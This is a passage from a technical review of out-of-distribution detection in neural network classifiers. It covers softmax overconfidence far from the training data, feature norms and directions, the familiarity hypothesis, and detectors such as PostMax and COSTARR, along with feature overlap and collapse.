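The proof again relies on the input eventually remaining within a single piece. It assumes that in this piece the matrix V of every network has no zero entries, so each logit responds to each input value. All four measures then approach fixed levels as the input value grows. For a single network, if the growing value also changes each class's logit at a different rate, the confidence approaches 100%.

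The fixed level that uncertainty approaches far from the training data can be high. Suppose that, far from the data, one member of a two-member ensemble gives "cat" a probability of 1 and the other gives "dog" a probability of 1. The average is 50% for each class, and the mutual information settles at log 2, or 0.69, the highest value possible with two classes. A detector would reject this input. If both members give "cat" a probability of 1, the mutual information falls to zero and the detector accepts the input. The theorem rules out only uncertainty that keeps growing with distance. The paper's broader conclusion, that these measures can't reliably detect OOD inputs, also depends on how often the networks agree. A 2020 draft by Ulmer and Cinà claimed that all four measures reach perfect certainty, under the stronger assumption that class probabilities only rise or only fall with each input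 value. The published theorem drops both that claim and that assumption.

The experiments used two crescent-shaped classes in a plane. Single networks and ordinary ensembles had large open-ended regions of constant uncertainty. These regions were much less clear in an ensemble trained to keep its members different. The no-zeros assumption fails where a decision boundary runs parallel to the direction of scaling. In one plot, about 6.3% of the points had a matrix with at least one zero entry.

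Averaging over many possible final layers can also keep confidence below 100%. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) replaces the last layer's weights in a two-class network with a Gaussian distribution. Far along a ray, the average lead grows in proportion to α, but so does its spread across the distribution. The averaged confidence depends on the ratio of the two, which approaches a finite limit. A wider Gaussian brings the confidence closer to 50%.

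### Do bounded pixel values make the theorem irrelevant?

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, whereas pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Pearce and colleagues add that images, text and audio all have bounded input ranges, and that checking whether an input is within range is trivial. They also question whether a digit with magnified pixel values should count as OOD. A brightened 7 is still a 7, so high confidence in "7" may be correct.

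They trace the worry to plots of classifiers with two inputs, where the most obvious way to create an outlier is to multiply a training example by a large number. With thousands of inputs, an example can differ from the training data in many other ways, and an image from another dataset is not a scaled-up copy of a training image.

This objection rules out the scaled noise. A random colour image of CIFAR's size has 3,072 values, and the largest is almost certain to exceed 0.99, so scaling the image up by much more than 1% pushes that value past the maximum of 1. Even the factor of 1.5 used for MNIST produces an image no camera would record.

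The projected images are in range, however, and nearly all of them still got over 95% confidence. So the networks are confident on some valid images that look nothing like the training data. But projection takes an image off its ray, so the theorem doesn't explain this result. The images also vary much less than 10,000 trials might suggest. At the median factor for SVHN, 96% of the values are at their maximum, so the picture is almost plain white. The 99.9% in the table may mostly reflect how one network responds to white images.

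In a second experiment, Hein and colleagues produced high confidence without scaling the input. They started with smoothed noise images, on which the four networks had a mean confidence of 46% to 83%. They then changed each pixel by at most 0.3, searching for the changes that gave the highest confidence. Mean confidence rose to 100% for all four networks. Like the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, these images are worst cases found by a search.

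On ordinary images, the networks' confidence was far from the theorem's limit. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 74% to 80% confidence on four other image datasets, compared with 95% on its own test set. Pearce and colleagues attribute such gaps to deep layers filtering out whatever doesn't resemble the training classes.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) measured both kinds of failure on the same networks. One test used uniform noise multiplied by 10,000. The other used four image datasets and two kinds of noise, all within the normal pixel range, and averaged the results. The table gives the FPR95 of softmax confidence after standard training.

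| Training set | Noise × 10,000 | Inputs in the normal range |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 10.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100.0% | 70.6% |
| SVHN | 99.4% | 23.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100.0% | 77.2% |

Every network fails on the scaled noise, as the theorem predicts, but error rates in the normal range vary from 11% to 77%. An engineer can therefore infer almost nothing about how a network will handle a photograph from its failure in the limit.

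Rashid and colleagues propose adding a "none of these" class whose logit is a weighted sum of the squared features, with positive weights. Far along a ray, the ordinary logits grow in proportion to α and the new one in proportion to α², so the extra class eventually has the largest logit for almost every input. This cut the FPR95 on scaled noise to zero for all five training sets. An extra class with an ordinary linear logit, trained on the same outlier images, did not reliably reject scaled noise. Its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 averaged 20% and varied widely between runs. On ordinary images in the normal range, however, the squared logit made no measurable difference. Its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 6.0%, compared with 5.7% for the linear version, a difference well within the margin of error.

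The bounded-input objection is weaker for data with no natural maximum, such as laboratory values, prices or raw sensor readings. A range check still helps with such data, but someone has to choose the limits.

### Layer normalisation and other activations

Many current networks fall outside the theorem because they aren't pure ReLU networks. Transformers usually include layer normalisation, which takes the activations produced by one input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the activations also doubles the standard deviation, so the output doesn't change. Rashid and colleagues point out that everything computed after this step, including the logits, stays bounded, so confidence can't approach 100% as the input is scaled up. This holds only if no skip connection carries unnormalised activations past the last such layer. Batch normalisation doesn't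 bound the logits, because after training it uses stored averages and so only multiplies and adds fixed numbers.

Softmax confidence can be extreme even when the logits are bounded. With 768 features, layer normalisation produces a vector of length about 27.7 before any learned rescaling. If ten class weight vectors of length 1 are evenly spread and the feature vector points along one of them, that class's logit is 30.8 higher than each of the others. The confidence is then within one part in a trillion of 100%.

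Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, analysed how training affects such a bound in infinitely wide networks that predict a number and are trained to convergence on squared error. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the expected output (averaged over random starting weights) grow without limit as the input moves away from the training data. With a single layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network, the expected output stays bounded for every finite training set. In experiments with small ReLU networks, the outputs of the plain networks continued the local trend in a straight line beyond the training data, while those of the normalised networks soon levelled off.

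The bounded result extends to nearly all popular activation functions, including GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU and common in transformers. It also covers architectures with attention if they begin with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their own theorem holds for GELU networks. It seems likely to hold without normalisation, since GELU and ReLU become nearly identical for large positive or negative inputs.

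Ziomek and colleagues also show that a normalised network has bounded outputs for any fixed weights, but that weights fitting the training data equally well can have arbitrarily large bounds, which is why they had to analyse training. Their guarantee relies on squared error, which no longer falls as outputs grow once the predictions match the targets. A softmax classifier trains on cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the correct class's logit moves further above the others, so the guarantee doesn't apply to its confidence.

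## The length and direction of unfamiliar feature vectors

Whether an ordinary photograph ends up in a confident region depends mainly on two numbers, the feature norm ‖z‖ and the cosine of the angle between z and the nearest class weight vector. Pearce and colleagues combined them in an approximation that they offer as a mental model of softmax confidence:

confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖z‖ (1/(K − 1) + c))),

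where K is the number of classes and c is the largest cosine between z and any class weight vector. They interpret ‖z‖ as the strength of the class features in the input, and c as the familiarity of their combination. Confidence rises with both.

The formula assumes that the weight vectors are evenly spread, with length 1 and no biases. It also assumes that z has a cosine of −1/(K − 1) with every weight vector except the nearest, which is exactly true only when z points straight along a class weight vector. Evenly spread weight vectors sum to zero, so the K cosines must sum to zero too, and lowering the largest one raises the others on average. The formula leaves this out and therefore overstates confidence for vectors that point away from all the classes. If we keep the sum at zero, confidence can't exceed

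1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖z‖ c K/(K − 1))).

A vector reaches this limit when all its rival logits are equal, for instance when the part of z perpendicular to the class axis lies in directions that don't affect the softmax output. The table compares the two formulas for ten classes.

| Feature vector | Norm | Largest cosine | Approximation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and well aligned | 10 | 0.9 | 99.96% | 99.96% |
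| Short | 4 | 0.9 | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Oddly directed | 10 | 0.3 | 87.1% | 75.7% |

For a vector that is both short and far from every class axis, with norm 4 and cosine 0.3, the approximation gives 36.5% confidence, but the true value is at most 29.7%. The error is larger with few classes. In the earlier three-class case, at norm 5 and 50 degrees off the axis, the approximation gives 99.3%, while the exact value is 81.8%. The approximation is a reasonable guide to whether confidence rises or falls, but not to its value when z is far from every class axis.

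### Deep networks as filters

Pearce and colleagues argue that deep networks tend to give unfamiliar images feature vectors that are short and point in unusual directions. A convolutional layer applies small grids of weights across an image, and each grid gives its largest output where the incoming activations match its pattern. Training tunes the later layers to detect what separates the known classes and discard the rest. A teapot has no whiskers, paws or mane, so it should activate the animal features only weakly, which makes z short. Its handle might still activate a feature that normally responds to tails, but without the features for ears and fur that usually activate with it, so z points in an unusual direction.

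To check this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on each of five image datasets, using the other four as OOD data. Both the norm and the largest cosine tended to be lower for OOD images. They found that deeper networks filter more strongly. A classifier with only two inputs has almost nothing to filter, which is one reason they consider plots of such classifiers misleading.

A further experiment tested the filter on random inputs. The researchers shrank handwritten digits to 9 × 9 pixels, made every pixel black or white, and trained a convolutional network on the result. They then drew 2²⁷ of the 2⁸¹ possible images at random, about 134 million (the paper rounds this to 100 million), and looked at the five that the network most confidently classified as each digit. These images were noisy, but all contained features resembling the training digits.

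So the network's confidence was highest where a filter's response should be highest. But only the top few of the 134 million images were examined, so we don't know how many shapeless ones also got high confidence. Random pixels also almost never form a shoe or a letter, which could share strokes with a digit. A search can still find exceptions, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their fooling images.

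### Feature norms of classes left out of training

Open-set splits, which hold out classes from a single dataset, avoid differences in norm that come only from the camera or the style of the pictures. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) used standard splits to train VGG32, a small convolutional network, on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and test it on all ten. Their plot of average feature norms over training, reproduced in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022), shows much smaller norms for the four unseen classes than for the six known ones. The network reached 94.6% accuracy on the known classes and an AUROC of 87.7% for telling known from unseen classes.

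Dietterich and Guyer used a similar split to find out why the vectors were shorter. On average, images of known classes activated about 10 features above a level of 1, compared with about 6 for images of unseen classes. Images of unseen classes activated fewer features at almost every level Dietterich and Guyer tested, so the shorter vectors didn't come from one or two missing features.

The familiarity hypothesis is that a detector based on the maximum logit works mainly because unfamiliar images lack familiar features, rather than because the network detects something new. If most of the features with positive weights for "cat" are inactive, the cat logit will be low, whatever else is in the image.

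### What happens when the object is blurred

To test the hypothesis, Dietterich and Guyer needed to know which features respond to the object and which to the background. They used PASCAL VOC, a dataset that marks the outline of each object, and trained a classifier on eight of its classes, including dogs, boats and trains. Another seven, including cats, cars and sofas, served as novel classes. PASCAL supplied only 3,794 suitable images, so they added about 295,000 matching images from ImageNet.

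For each image, they heavily blurred the object in a copy, left the background alone, and compared the features of the two versions. If blurring lowers a feature's activation, the feature responds to the presence of something on the object, and if blurring raises it, the feature responds to the absence of something there. Each kind can have a positive or negative weight for the predicted class, which gives four groups.

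The researchers then measured how much each group lowered the predicted class's logit for an image of a novel class, compared with that group's average contribution for known images of the predicted class. The table gives the results for the novel image with the lowest maximum logit.

| Effect of blurring a known object on the feature | Weight for the predicted class | Drop in the logit |
|---|---|---|
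| Lowers it | Positive | 6.232 |
| Raises it | Negative | 1.114 |
| Raises it | Positive | 0.050 |
| Lowers it | Negative | 0.130 |

In the most extreme image, missing features with positive weights accounted for 83% of the total drop across the four groups. The same group also accounted for nearly all the variation across the 857 novel images. At the other end of the range, its effect reversed, and the novel images activated the predicted class's features more strongly than the average known image did. Those images are cases of feature bleed, and they can't be identified as novel by their activation strength.

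The AUROC for separating known from novel images was only 67.1%. Blurring the objects in the known images but not in the novel ones lowered it to 54.0%, close to chance. The detector scored known objects without their details much like novel objects, as the hypothesis predicts. It can therefore also mistake a partly hidden object from a known class, such as a dog, for a novel one.

However, the four groups exclude features that barely change when a known object of the predicted class is blurred. Suppose the classifier labels a motorbike "dog". A wheel feature would barely activate in ordinary dog pictures, blurred or not, so the four groups would exclude it even if it had a negative weight for "dog" and the motorbike activated it strongly. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that missing features matter, but weaker evidence that new ones don't.

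Dietterich and Guyer also point out that this kind of detection will fail when a picture contains both a familiar and a novel object. A dog next to a teapot activates all the usual dog features, so the maximum logit stays high. They suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately.

### Drift towards a constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* that if the features shrink, the network's biases tend to determine the output. They compared predictions with the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that gives the lowest average training loss if the network ignores its input. For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, that prediction is a 10% probability for each class.

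They trained image and text models on eight datasets with three kinds of loss. To measure how unusual a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the models' predictions generally came to the constant solution.

The researchers measured activations in two of the networks, a digit classifier shown rotated digits and a CIFAR-10 classifier shown noisy images. They multiplied each layer's activation vector by that layer's weights and recorded the length of the result. In the later layers, this length shrank as the images became more unusual, and a growing share of the activation vector lay in directions to which the weights barely respond. The measured length falls both when the activation vector gets shorter and when it turns toward those directions, so it doesn't separate norm from direction. When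 the researchers set the activations near the end of the network to zero and let only the biases through, the output closely matched the constant solution.

Kang and colleagues proved a version of this for deep ReLU networks with two classes. Training pushes each layer's weights towards responding to essentially one direction. If an OOD input's activations have little or no component in that direction at any layer, the final output is small. The proof covers only inputs of length at most 1, so it doesn't conflict with Hein and colleagues' theorem about scaled-up inputs.

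The drift is useful because an engineer can choose what the network drifts towards. Kang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to predict a reward of +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining. As they added noise to the test images, the model's predictions approached these values and it abstained more often. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data.

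The researchers also found exceptions. Digits altered by an adversarial attack produced larger activations than ordinary digits in every layer, and predictions farther from the constant. A model that estimates age from face photographs behaved as expected when the images were blurred, but when the researchers added speckled noise, the activations grew and the predicted ages rose. They guess that the model had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the noise contained a feature the model detects, and filtering does not protect against that.

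Most of these tests involve covariate shift, such as a sketch of a known object or a review by a new customer, rather than new classes. The results are averages over whole datasets, so they are some evidence that unfamiliar images don't generally get extreme confidence, but individual images from new classes can still get it.

### PostMax and the case for larger norms

Cruz and colleagues (2024) later reported a result that seems to contradict all this. In *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, they found that unknown images have larger feature norms than known ones in large modern networks, which they called surprising. Their detector, PostMax, divides the logits by the feature norm, then converts the result into a probability using a distribution designed for extreme values.

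Without the bias term, a logit divided by ‖z‖ is the length of the class weight vector times the cosine of the angle between that vector and z. Suppose the weight vectors have length 1, a known image has norm 10 and cosine 0.6, and an unknown image has norm 14 and cosine 0.45. Their largest logits are 6 and 6.3, so the unknown image wrongly ranks as more familiar. Dividing by the norm gives 0.6 and 0.45, which corrects the order. But if the unknown image instead has norm 6 and cosine 0.65, its logit of 3.9 is correctly below 6, and division reverses the order because 0.65 is greater than 0.6. Dividing by the norm is therefore most useful when unknown images have long feature vectors, and can make the ranking worse when those vectors are short.

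In *COSTARR* (2025), Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues disputed the earlier explanation. They noted that other teams had found smaller norms for unknown images, and that in one of Vaze and colleagues' plots, some known classes had smaller norms than the unknown images and others had larger ones. They saw no consistent pattern. They think PostMax works because the norm includes activations that have little weight in the predicted class's logit, and so keeps information that the logit loses.

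Rabinowitz and colleagues' own detection results give indirect evidence about one large network, the vision transformer Hiera-H. They compared detectors on four sets of unknown images, using a measure that weights known and unknown images equally and a cut-off chosen in advance on other data. PostMax beat the maximum logit by 2.8 to 11.9 percentage points, but beat softmax confidence by only 0.1 to 5.0. Softmax confidence also beat the maximum logit on all four sets.

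On Dietterich and Guyer's smaller convolutional networks, the maximum logit instead beat softmax confidence, by 0.5 to 3.3 points of AUROC on five benchmarks. This is consistent with the norm helping detection in those networks and hurting it in Hiera-H. But the two papers used different measures and different unknown images, and detection scores are only indirect evidence about norms.

### Why the measurements might disagree

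The simplest possibility is that averages hide differences between classes, in which case both teams could be right about the same network. Suppose one known class has an average norm of 6, another has 14, and the unknown images average 9. With equal numbers of each class, the known images average 10, so the unknown ones look shorter. But if the network assigns most of the unknown images to the first class, they are longer on average than the known images in that class, which are the ones they need to be told apart from.

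Image quality can cause a similar confusion. *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* (2023) found considerable overlap between the feature norms of known and unknown people in a standard face-recognition network. Photographs from the LFW dataset gave long vectors, while those from IJB-C gave short ones, and the paper links such differences to image quality. A sharp picture of a stranger could therefore have a longer feature vector than a blurred picture of someone the system knows. If a benchmark takes its unknown images from a higher-quality source than its known ones, the norms may partly measure image quality.

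Pretraining could matter more. The filtering argument assumes that the network never learned features for the unknown class, but large models often start from broader datasets. Vaze and colleagues noted that their vision transformer's pretraining data included categories they treated as unseen. A teapot can activate many features in a network that has learned to recognise teapots, even if later training used only three animal labels. To prevent this leakage, van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026). They describe smaller norms for unknown images as the usual finding.

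Training on more classes doesn't reverse the pattern by itself. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on ten CIFAR-100 classes and another on the same ten plus eighty more, then tested both on ten classes that were in neither training set. The extra classes raised the average activation from 0.34 to 0.51 and the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, but unseen classes still activated fewer features than known ones. So if pretraining explains the large norms, the more likely reason is that the pretraining data included the supposedly unknown categories or very similar ones.

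How to interpret the norm also depends on where the network normalises its activations. Kang and colleagues found similar trends in small networks with no normalisation, batch normalisation and layer normalisation. But many vision transformers apply layer normalisation immediately before the final linear layer, so an image that activates the same features at a quarter of the strength doesn't get a shorter vector. For example, the activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) both become about (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). The network then multiplies each feature by a learned constant and adds another, so any remaining difference in norm depends on which features are active rather than on how strongly the image activates them overall. In such a network, a longer vector for an unknown image wouldn't contradict the filtering account, because filtering could still have weakened the activations before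 normalisation. Measuring the norm before and after that step would show whether this had happened in a given model.

Architecture alone can't explain every difference. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide z by ‖z‖ᵅ, where α = 0 leaves the norm unchanged and α = 1 removes it. They used a ResNet-18 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Removing nearly all of the norm worked best on CIFAR-10, while keeping most of it worked better on ImageNet-200. The researchers attribute this to the norm containing useful information on more varied data. But their detector measures how sharply the network's energy score curves around z, and that curvature vanishes when the norm is large. The best α therefore reflects this side effect as well as any difference between known and unknown images.

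The choice of unknown images also matters for methods that train the network to shorten the feature vectors of example outliers. Van den Bergh and colleagues found that this works on small CIFAR benchmarks, where the outliers look little like the known classes, but can fail on ImageNet when they look similar. The training then also shortens the vectors of the similar known classes, and accuracy on those classes falls as the vectors get shorter. The researchers call this magnitude collapse. No detector applied afterwards can restore the lost information. The researchers conclude that small benchmarks don't predict how such methods will perform at scale.

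Doubling the norm of the oddly directed vector in the first table raises the limit on its confidence from 75.7% to 98.9%. An engineer who relies on unfamiliar images having short feature vectors should therefore check the norms in the network in use. The check should cover each predicted class separately and use unfamiliar images similar in quality to the known ones.

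## When an unfamiliar input resembles a known class in feature space

An unfamiliar input can also get a feature vector whose length and direction are typical of a known class. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three classes of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. When ankle boots were one of the three, the network gave handwritten digits much the same activations as boots and labelled them "ankle boot" with high confidence. The digits' features fell among those of the boots, so the unbounded regions beyond the training data don't explain this error.

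An OOD input can resemble a training input in two ways. In true overlap, both have the same or nearly the same feature vector z, so any score computed from z will be similar for both, whether it uses probabilities, logits or distances. In apparent overlap, the feature vectors differ, but the logits are the same because the difference is orthogonal to every class weight vector.

If a teapot has the same feature vector as the toy classifier's cat, z = (2, 1), it also gets 98.2% confidence, and no detector that uses only z can reject the teapot without rejecting the cat. Suppose z also includes the earlier third feature, which doesn't affect any of the three class scores, and the cat is at (2, 1, 0) while the teapot is at (2, 1, 5). Both still get 98.2% confidence, but they are 5 units apart, so a detector that measures distance can separate them.

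An engineer can fix apparent overlap by computing a different score from the same network, but true overlap requires different features because the network loses the distinguishing information before the final layer.

True overlap also limits AUROC. Suppose a share s of the OOD inputs have features distributed exactly like those of known inputs. No score can rank these inputs better than chance, so AUROC can't exceed 1 − s/2. If 20% of the OOD inputs overlap in this way, AUROC is at most 90%.

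### Dividing up the lost AUROC

Pearce and colleagues estimated how much of the detection error comes from overlap by comparing three scores on the ResNet-18 networks from their study of feature norms. The first was the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are nearly equal. The second was the same entropy after dividing the logits by 10, which breaks ties between inputs whose top probabilities are so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1. The third was a density score, which measures how likely z is under a mixture of Gaussian clusters fitted to the training features.

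The gain in AUROC from dividing the logits measures the loss due to rounding, which the researchers call saturation. The gain from switching to the density score measures the loss due to extrapolation, because this score can reject a vector far from the training clusters even when softmax gives one class a probability near 1. This second gain also includes the loss due to ambiguous training images, which lower the confidence cut-off. The researchers attribute the density score's remaining errors to feature overlap.

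| Training set | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, density | Points lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

In the paper's table, saturation did not reduce performance on any of the five datasets, although the caption incorrectly calls it the dominant cause. On average, overlap reduced performance more than extrapolation did, which Pearce and colleagues believe goes against the common intuition in the field.

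The results differed between datasets in a way the average does not show. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, extrapolation accounted for about six times as many lost points as overlap, so the usual account of softmax overconfidence fits those networks well. On the three colour photograph datasets, overlap accounted for more lost points than extrapolation, and on CIFAR-100 it accounted for almost nine times as many. By the ceiling formula, we would see a loss of 17.5 points if 35% of the OOD images were indistinguishable from CIFAR-100 images and the density score separated the rest perfectly.

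These overlap figures are best read as upper limits, because they count every mistake the Gaussian mixture makes as overlap, and the mixture only roughly describes where features fall. Pearce and colleagues tuned it at length, and it did better than the one alternative they tried, but a better score on the same features could only reduce the share attributed to overlap.

Even a perfect density estimate could make unfamiliar inputs seem harder to detect than they are. Suppose that the cat features are spread around a centre, where their density is highest, and that every teapot lands exactly on that centre. The density score would rank the teapots as the most familiar inputs, although a detector that checked for features at exactly that point could easily pick them out.

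The researchers chose the mixture's settings by their AUROC against OOD data, which makes the density score look somewhat better than it would on untested kinds of input. As a result, part of the loss due to overlap is counted as extrapolation. The subtraction also gives only the net gain, so if the density score detects one image that softmax misses and misses another that softmax detects, the two cancel.

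### Does pretraining remove the overlap?

Pearce and colleagues repeated the measurement with EfficientNet-B1, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it on each of five smaller datasets (satellite images, tumour tissue, pets, flowers and bean leaves), again using the other four as OOD data. Softmax entropy reached an average AUROC of 99.5% and the density score 100.0%. Saturation accounted for 0.3 points, extrapolation for 0.2 and overlap for none.

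They see pretraining as a promising remedy, because a network that has learned many kinds of features has more ways to distinguish an unfamiliar input from a known class. The experiment can't establish this, because the network and datasets changed along with the pretraining, and it included no EfficientNet trained from scratch for comparison. Telling a satellite image from a pet is also much easier than telling a CIFAR-10 image from a CIFAR-100 image.

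Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika compared CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without pretraining. Pretraining raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 77.6% to 83.8% across several OOD datasets, a useful gain that still left most of the gap to 100%.

### Testing what the features still contain

A more direct way to separate the two kinds of overlap is to train a detector on feature vectors labelled "known" or "novel". Garrepalli (2022) does this in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, using examples of the novel classes that a real system would not have. If this "oracle" succeeds, z contains the necessary information but the ordinary score does not use it. If it fails, the features are more likely to be the problem, although the oracle may also be too simple or have too few examples.

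A further test trains the features on the novel classes as well. If even that fails, the problem may be the architecture or the images. Garrepalli applied the two tests to several leading methods and concluded that both the features and the scores needed improvement.

Lee and Kang's experiment on dataset leakage also serves as an oracle test. On CIFAR-100, their linear detector performed far better than a distance-based score when it had trained on half of the OOD dataset. So the features contained a good deal of information that the distance did not use, and much of the overlap that a density or distance score would indicate was only apparent.

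But it performed worse than the distance-based score when the researchers left that dataset out of the fitting. The distinguishing direction was present in z, but fitting a detector without that dataset did not recover it. In practice, this apparent overlap can be almost as hard to remove as true overlap.

### Features that the predicted class ignores

Apparent overlap can arise because each class uses only some of the features. A wheel feature helps identify cars but not cats, so training gives it a large weight for "car" and a weight near zero for "cat". An unfamiliar object with wheels can then activate that feature strongly with almost no effect on its cat logit.

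Rabinowitz and colleagues' attenuation hypothesis is that small weights help the classifier tell the known classes apart but also hide activations that would expose an unknown input. In the networks they analysed, every feature had a high weight for at least one class and very low weights for others. The hidden features barely affect the logit of the winning class, but they do affect the logits of other classes, unlike the directions that softmax ignores altogether.

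Suppose a classifier has features for fur, ears, wheels and string, with "cat" weights of 2, 1, 0.05 and 0. A real cat produces feature values of (3, 2, 0, 0), which give a cat logit of 8. A toy cat on wheels, with a string to pull it, produces (3, 1.8, 4, 5). Its cat logit is 6 + 1.8 + 0.2 + 0, which is also 8.

Rabinowitz and colleagues' detector, COSTARR, compares the individual features before the classifier adds them up. It works as follows:

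1. Multiply each feature by the predicted class's weight. This gives (6, 2, 0, 0) for the real cat and (6, 1.8, 0.2, 0) for the toy.
2. Join these weighted features to the original ones, making a list of eight numbers.
3. Find the cosine between this list and the average list for correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply the result by the largest logit, which has also been rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

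If the average training cat has the same features as the real cat here, the similarity in step 3 is 1 for the real cat and 0.87 for the toy. With the weighted features alone, the toy's similarity would be above 0.999. Nearly all the difference therefore comes from the wheels and string, which the cat weights had suppressed.

The paper illustrates this with one ImageNet class and the Hiera-H transformer. Images of the class had a mean logit of 8.959, and the unknown images from the NINCO test set that the network most confidently assigned to it had a mean of 8.143. The mean COSTARR scores for the same two groups were 0.647 and 0.369. The relative gap is much larger for COSTARR, but how well a score separates two groups also depends on the spread within each group, which the means don't show.

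The benchmark results are better evidence. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested five ImageNet classifiers on four sets of unknown images, and COSTARR had the best accuracy in all twenty combinations. On NINCO, it beat softmax confidence by 1.8 to 4.4 percentage points. Its lead over PostMax, which divides by the feature norm, ranged from 0.1 to 7.0 points.

COSTARR also tends to reject an image from a known class if the network has misclassified it, because it compares the image with the average for the wrong class. The researchers point out that this may be welcome, since the prediction would be wrong anyway.

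It is less clear that attenuation explains the gains. The researchers tested COSTARR with only the weighted features and with only the original ones. They measured the share of known images that the system accepts and labels correctly, averaged over all possible rates of accepting unknown images. For Hiera-H on NINCO, the maximum logit scored 0.706, the weighted features alone 0.807, the original features alone 0.809, and full COSTARR 0.812.

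The weighted features have already been multiplied by the small weights, yet they account for 95% of the improvement. On this network, most of the information loss seems to occur when the classifier adds the weighted features together. For example, a cat with weighted features of 6 and 2 and an unknown object with weighted features of 2 and 6 both have a logit of 8, although neither feature has a small weight.

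ResNet-50 gave the opposite result, with 0.365 for the weighted features alone and 0.681 for the original ones. But both variants choose the class by similarity instead of logit, so some of that drop may come from assigning known images to the wrong class, which the measure also penalises.

### When the logits retain everything

If a classifier has more classes than features, its weight vectors can span the whole feature space, so that any change in z changes at least one logit. For example, an ImageNet classifier built on ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, has 1,000 classes and 768 features. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that softmax confidence can still fail to reflect a change in z, because it reduces all the logits to one number.

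At any point in feature space, confidence rises fastest in one direction. A small step in any of the 767 perpendicular directions leaves confidence unchanged to a first approximation. A large step can change it, because the direction of fastest increase varies from point to point.

The argument also applies to any smooth score that returns a single number, including a distance to the training data, so it doesn't show that softmax is an especially bad score. It explains how inputs with very different features can get the same score, and why a second score might help if it responds to different directions.

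Shin and Kim looked for such a score by removing from z the 512 directions in which the training features vary most. They measured how far the remainder lay from training examples of the predicted class, then combined this distance with softmax confidence. Adding the distance helped, and the combination matched or improved on softmax confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests with shifted images. Distances that mainly reflected the separation between classes added little, because softmax confidence already contained that information.

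The gains could be small. Two ViT-B/16 classifiers differed only in their fine-tuning. The one with weaker softmax confidence gained 0.42 points of AUROC, and the other gained 0.08. The task was to detect misclassified images of known classes, so these results don't show how much the method would help with unknown classes.

### Feature collapse

True overlap, called feature collapse, occurs when a network maps different inputs to the same or nearly the same feature vector. Unlike neural collapse, which concerns training images of a single class, feature collapse can involve inputs from outside the training data.

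Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, give a simple model of how training causes it. There are two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and each input is

x = ya + s,

where a is the direction that separates the classes and s is variation unrelated to the label. A linear network computes z = Ax and feeds it to a two-class classifier. The training loss includes a penalty on large weights. Any part of A that responds to directions perpendicular to a adds to the penalty without helping to predict the label, so the best A ignores those directions. If an OOD input differs from a training input by a shift δ perpendicular to a, its feature vector differs by Aδ = 0. The overlap is then exact.

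For example, a tissue classifier may be trained only on slides with the same pink stain. Colour can't help distinguish one tissue from another, so the training loss doesn't reward keeping it in z. A green-stained slide could then get the same feature vector as a pink one.

Yang and colleagues expect this to be common when all the training images share one visual context, such as microscopy or satellite photography. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks on eight such datasets, leaving out about a third of the classes in each. To measure how many directions the features varied along, they computed the effective rank, which is 7 when the variation is spread equally over seven directions.

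A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but on six of the eight datasets the effective rank was close to the number of training classes. It was about 8 for a satellite dataset with seven classes and about 5 for a tissue dataset with six. The exceptions were photographs of rocks and of household waste, which vary much more within each class. That fits the explanation, because a network has to keep more features to recognise a varied class.

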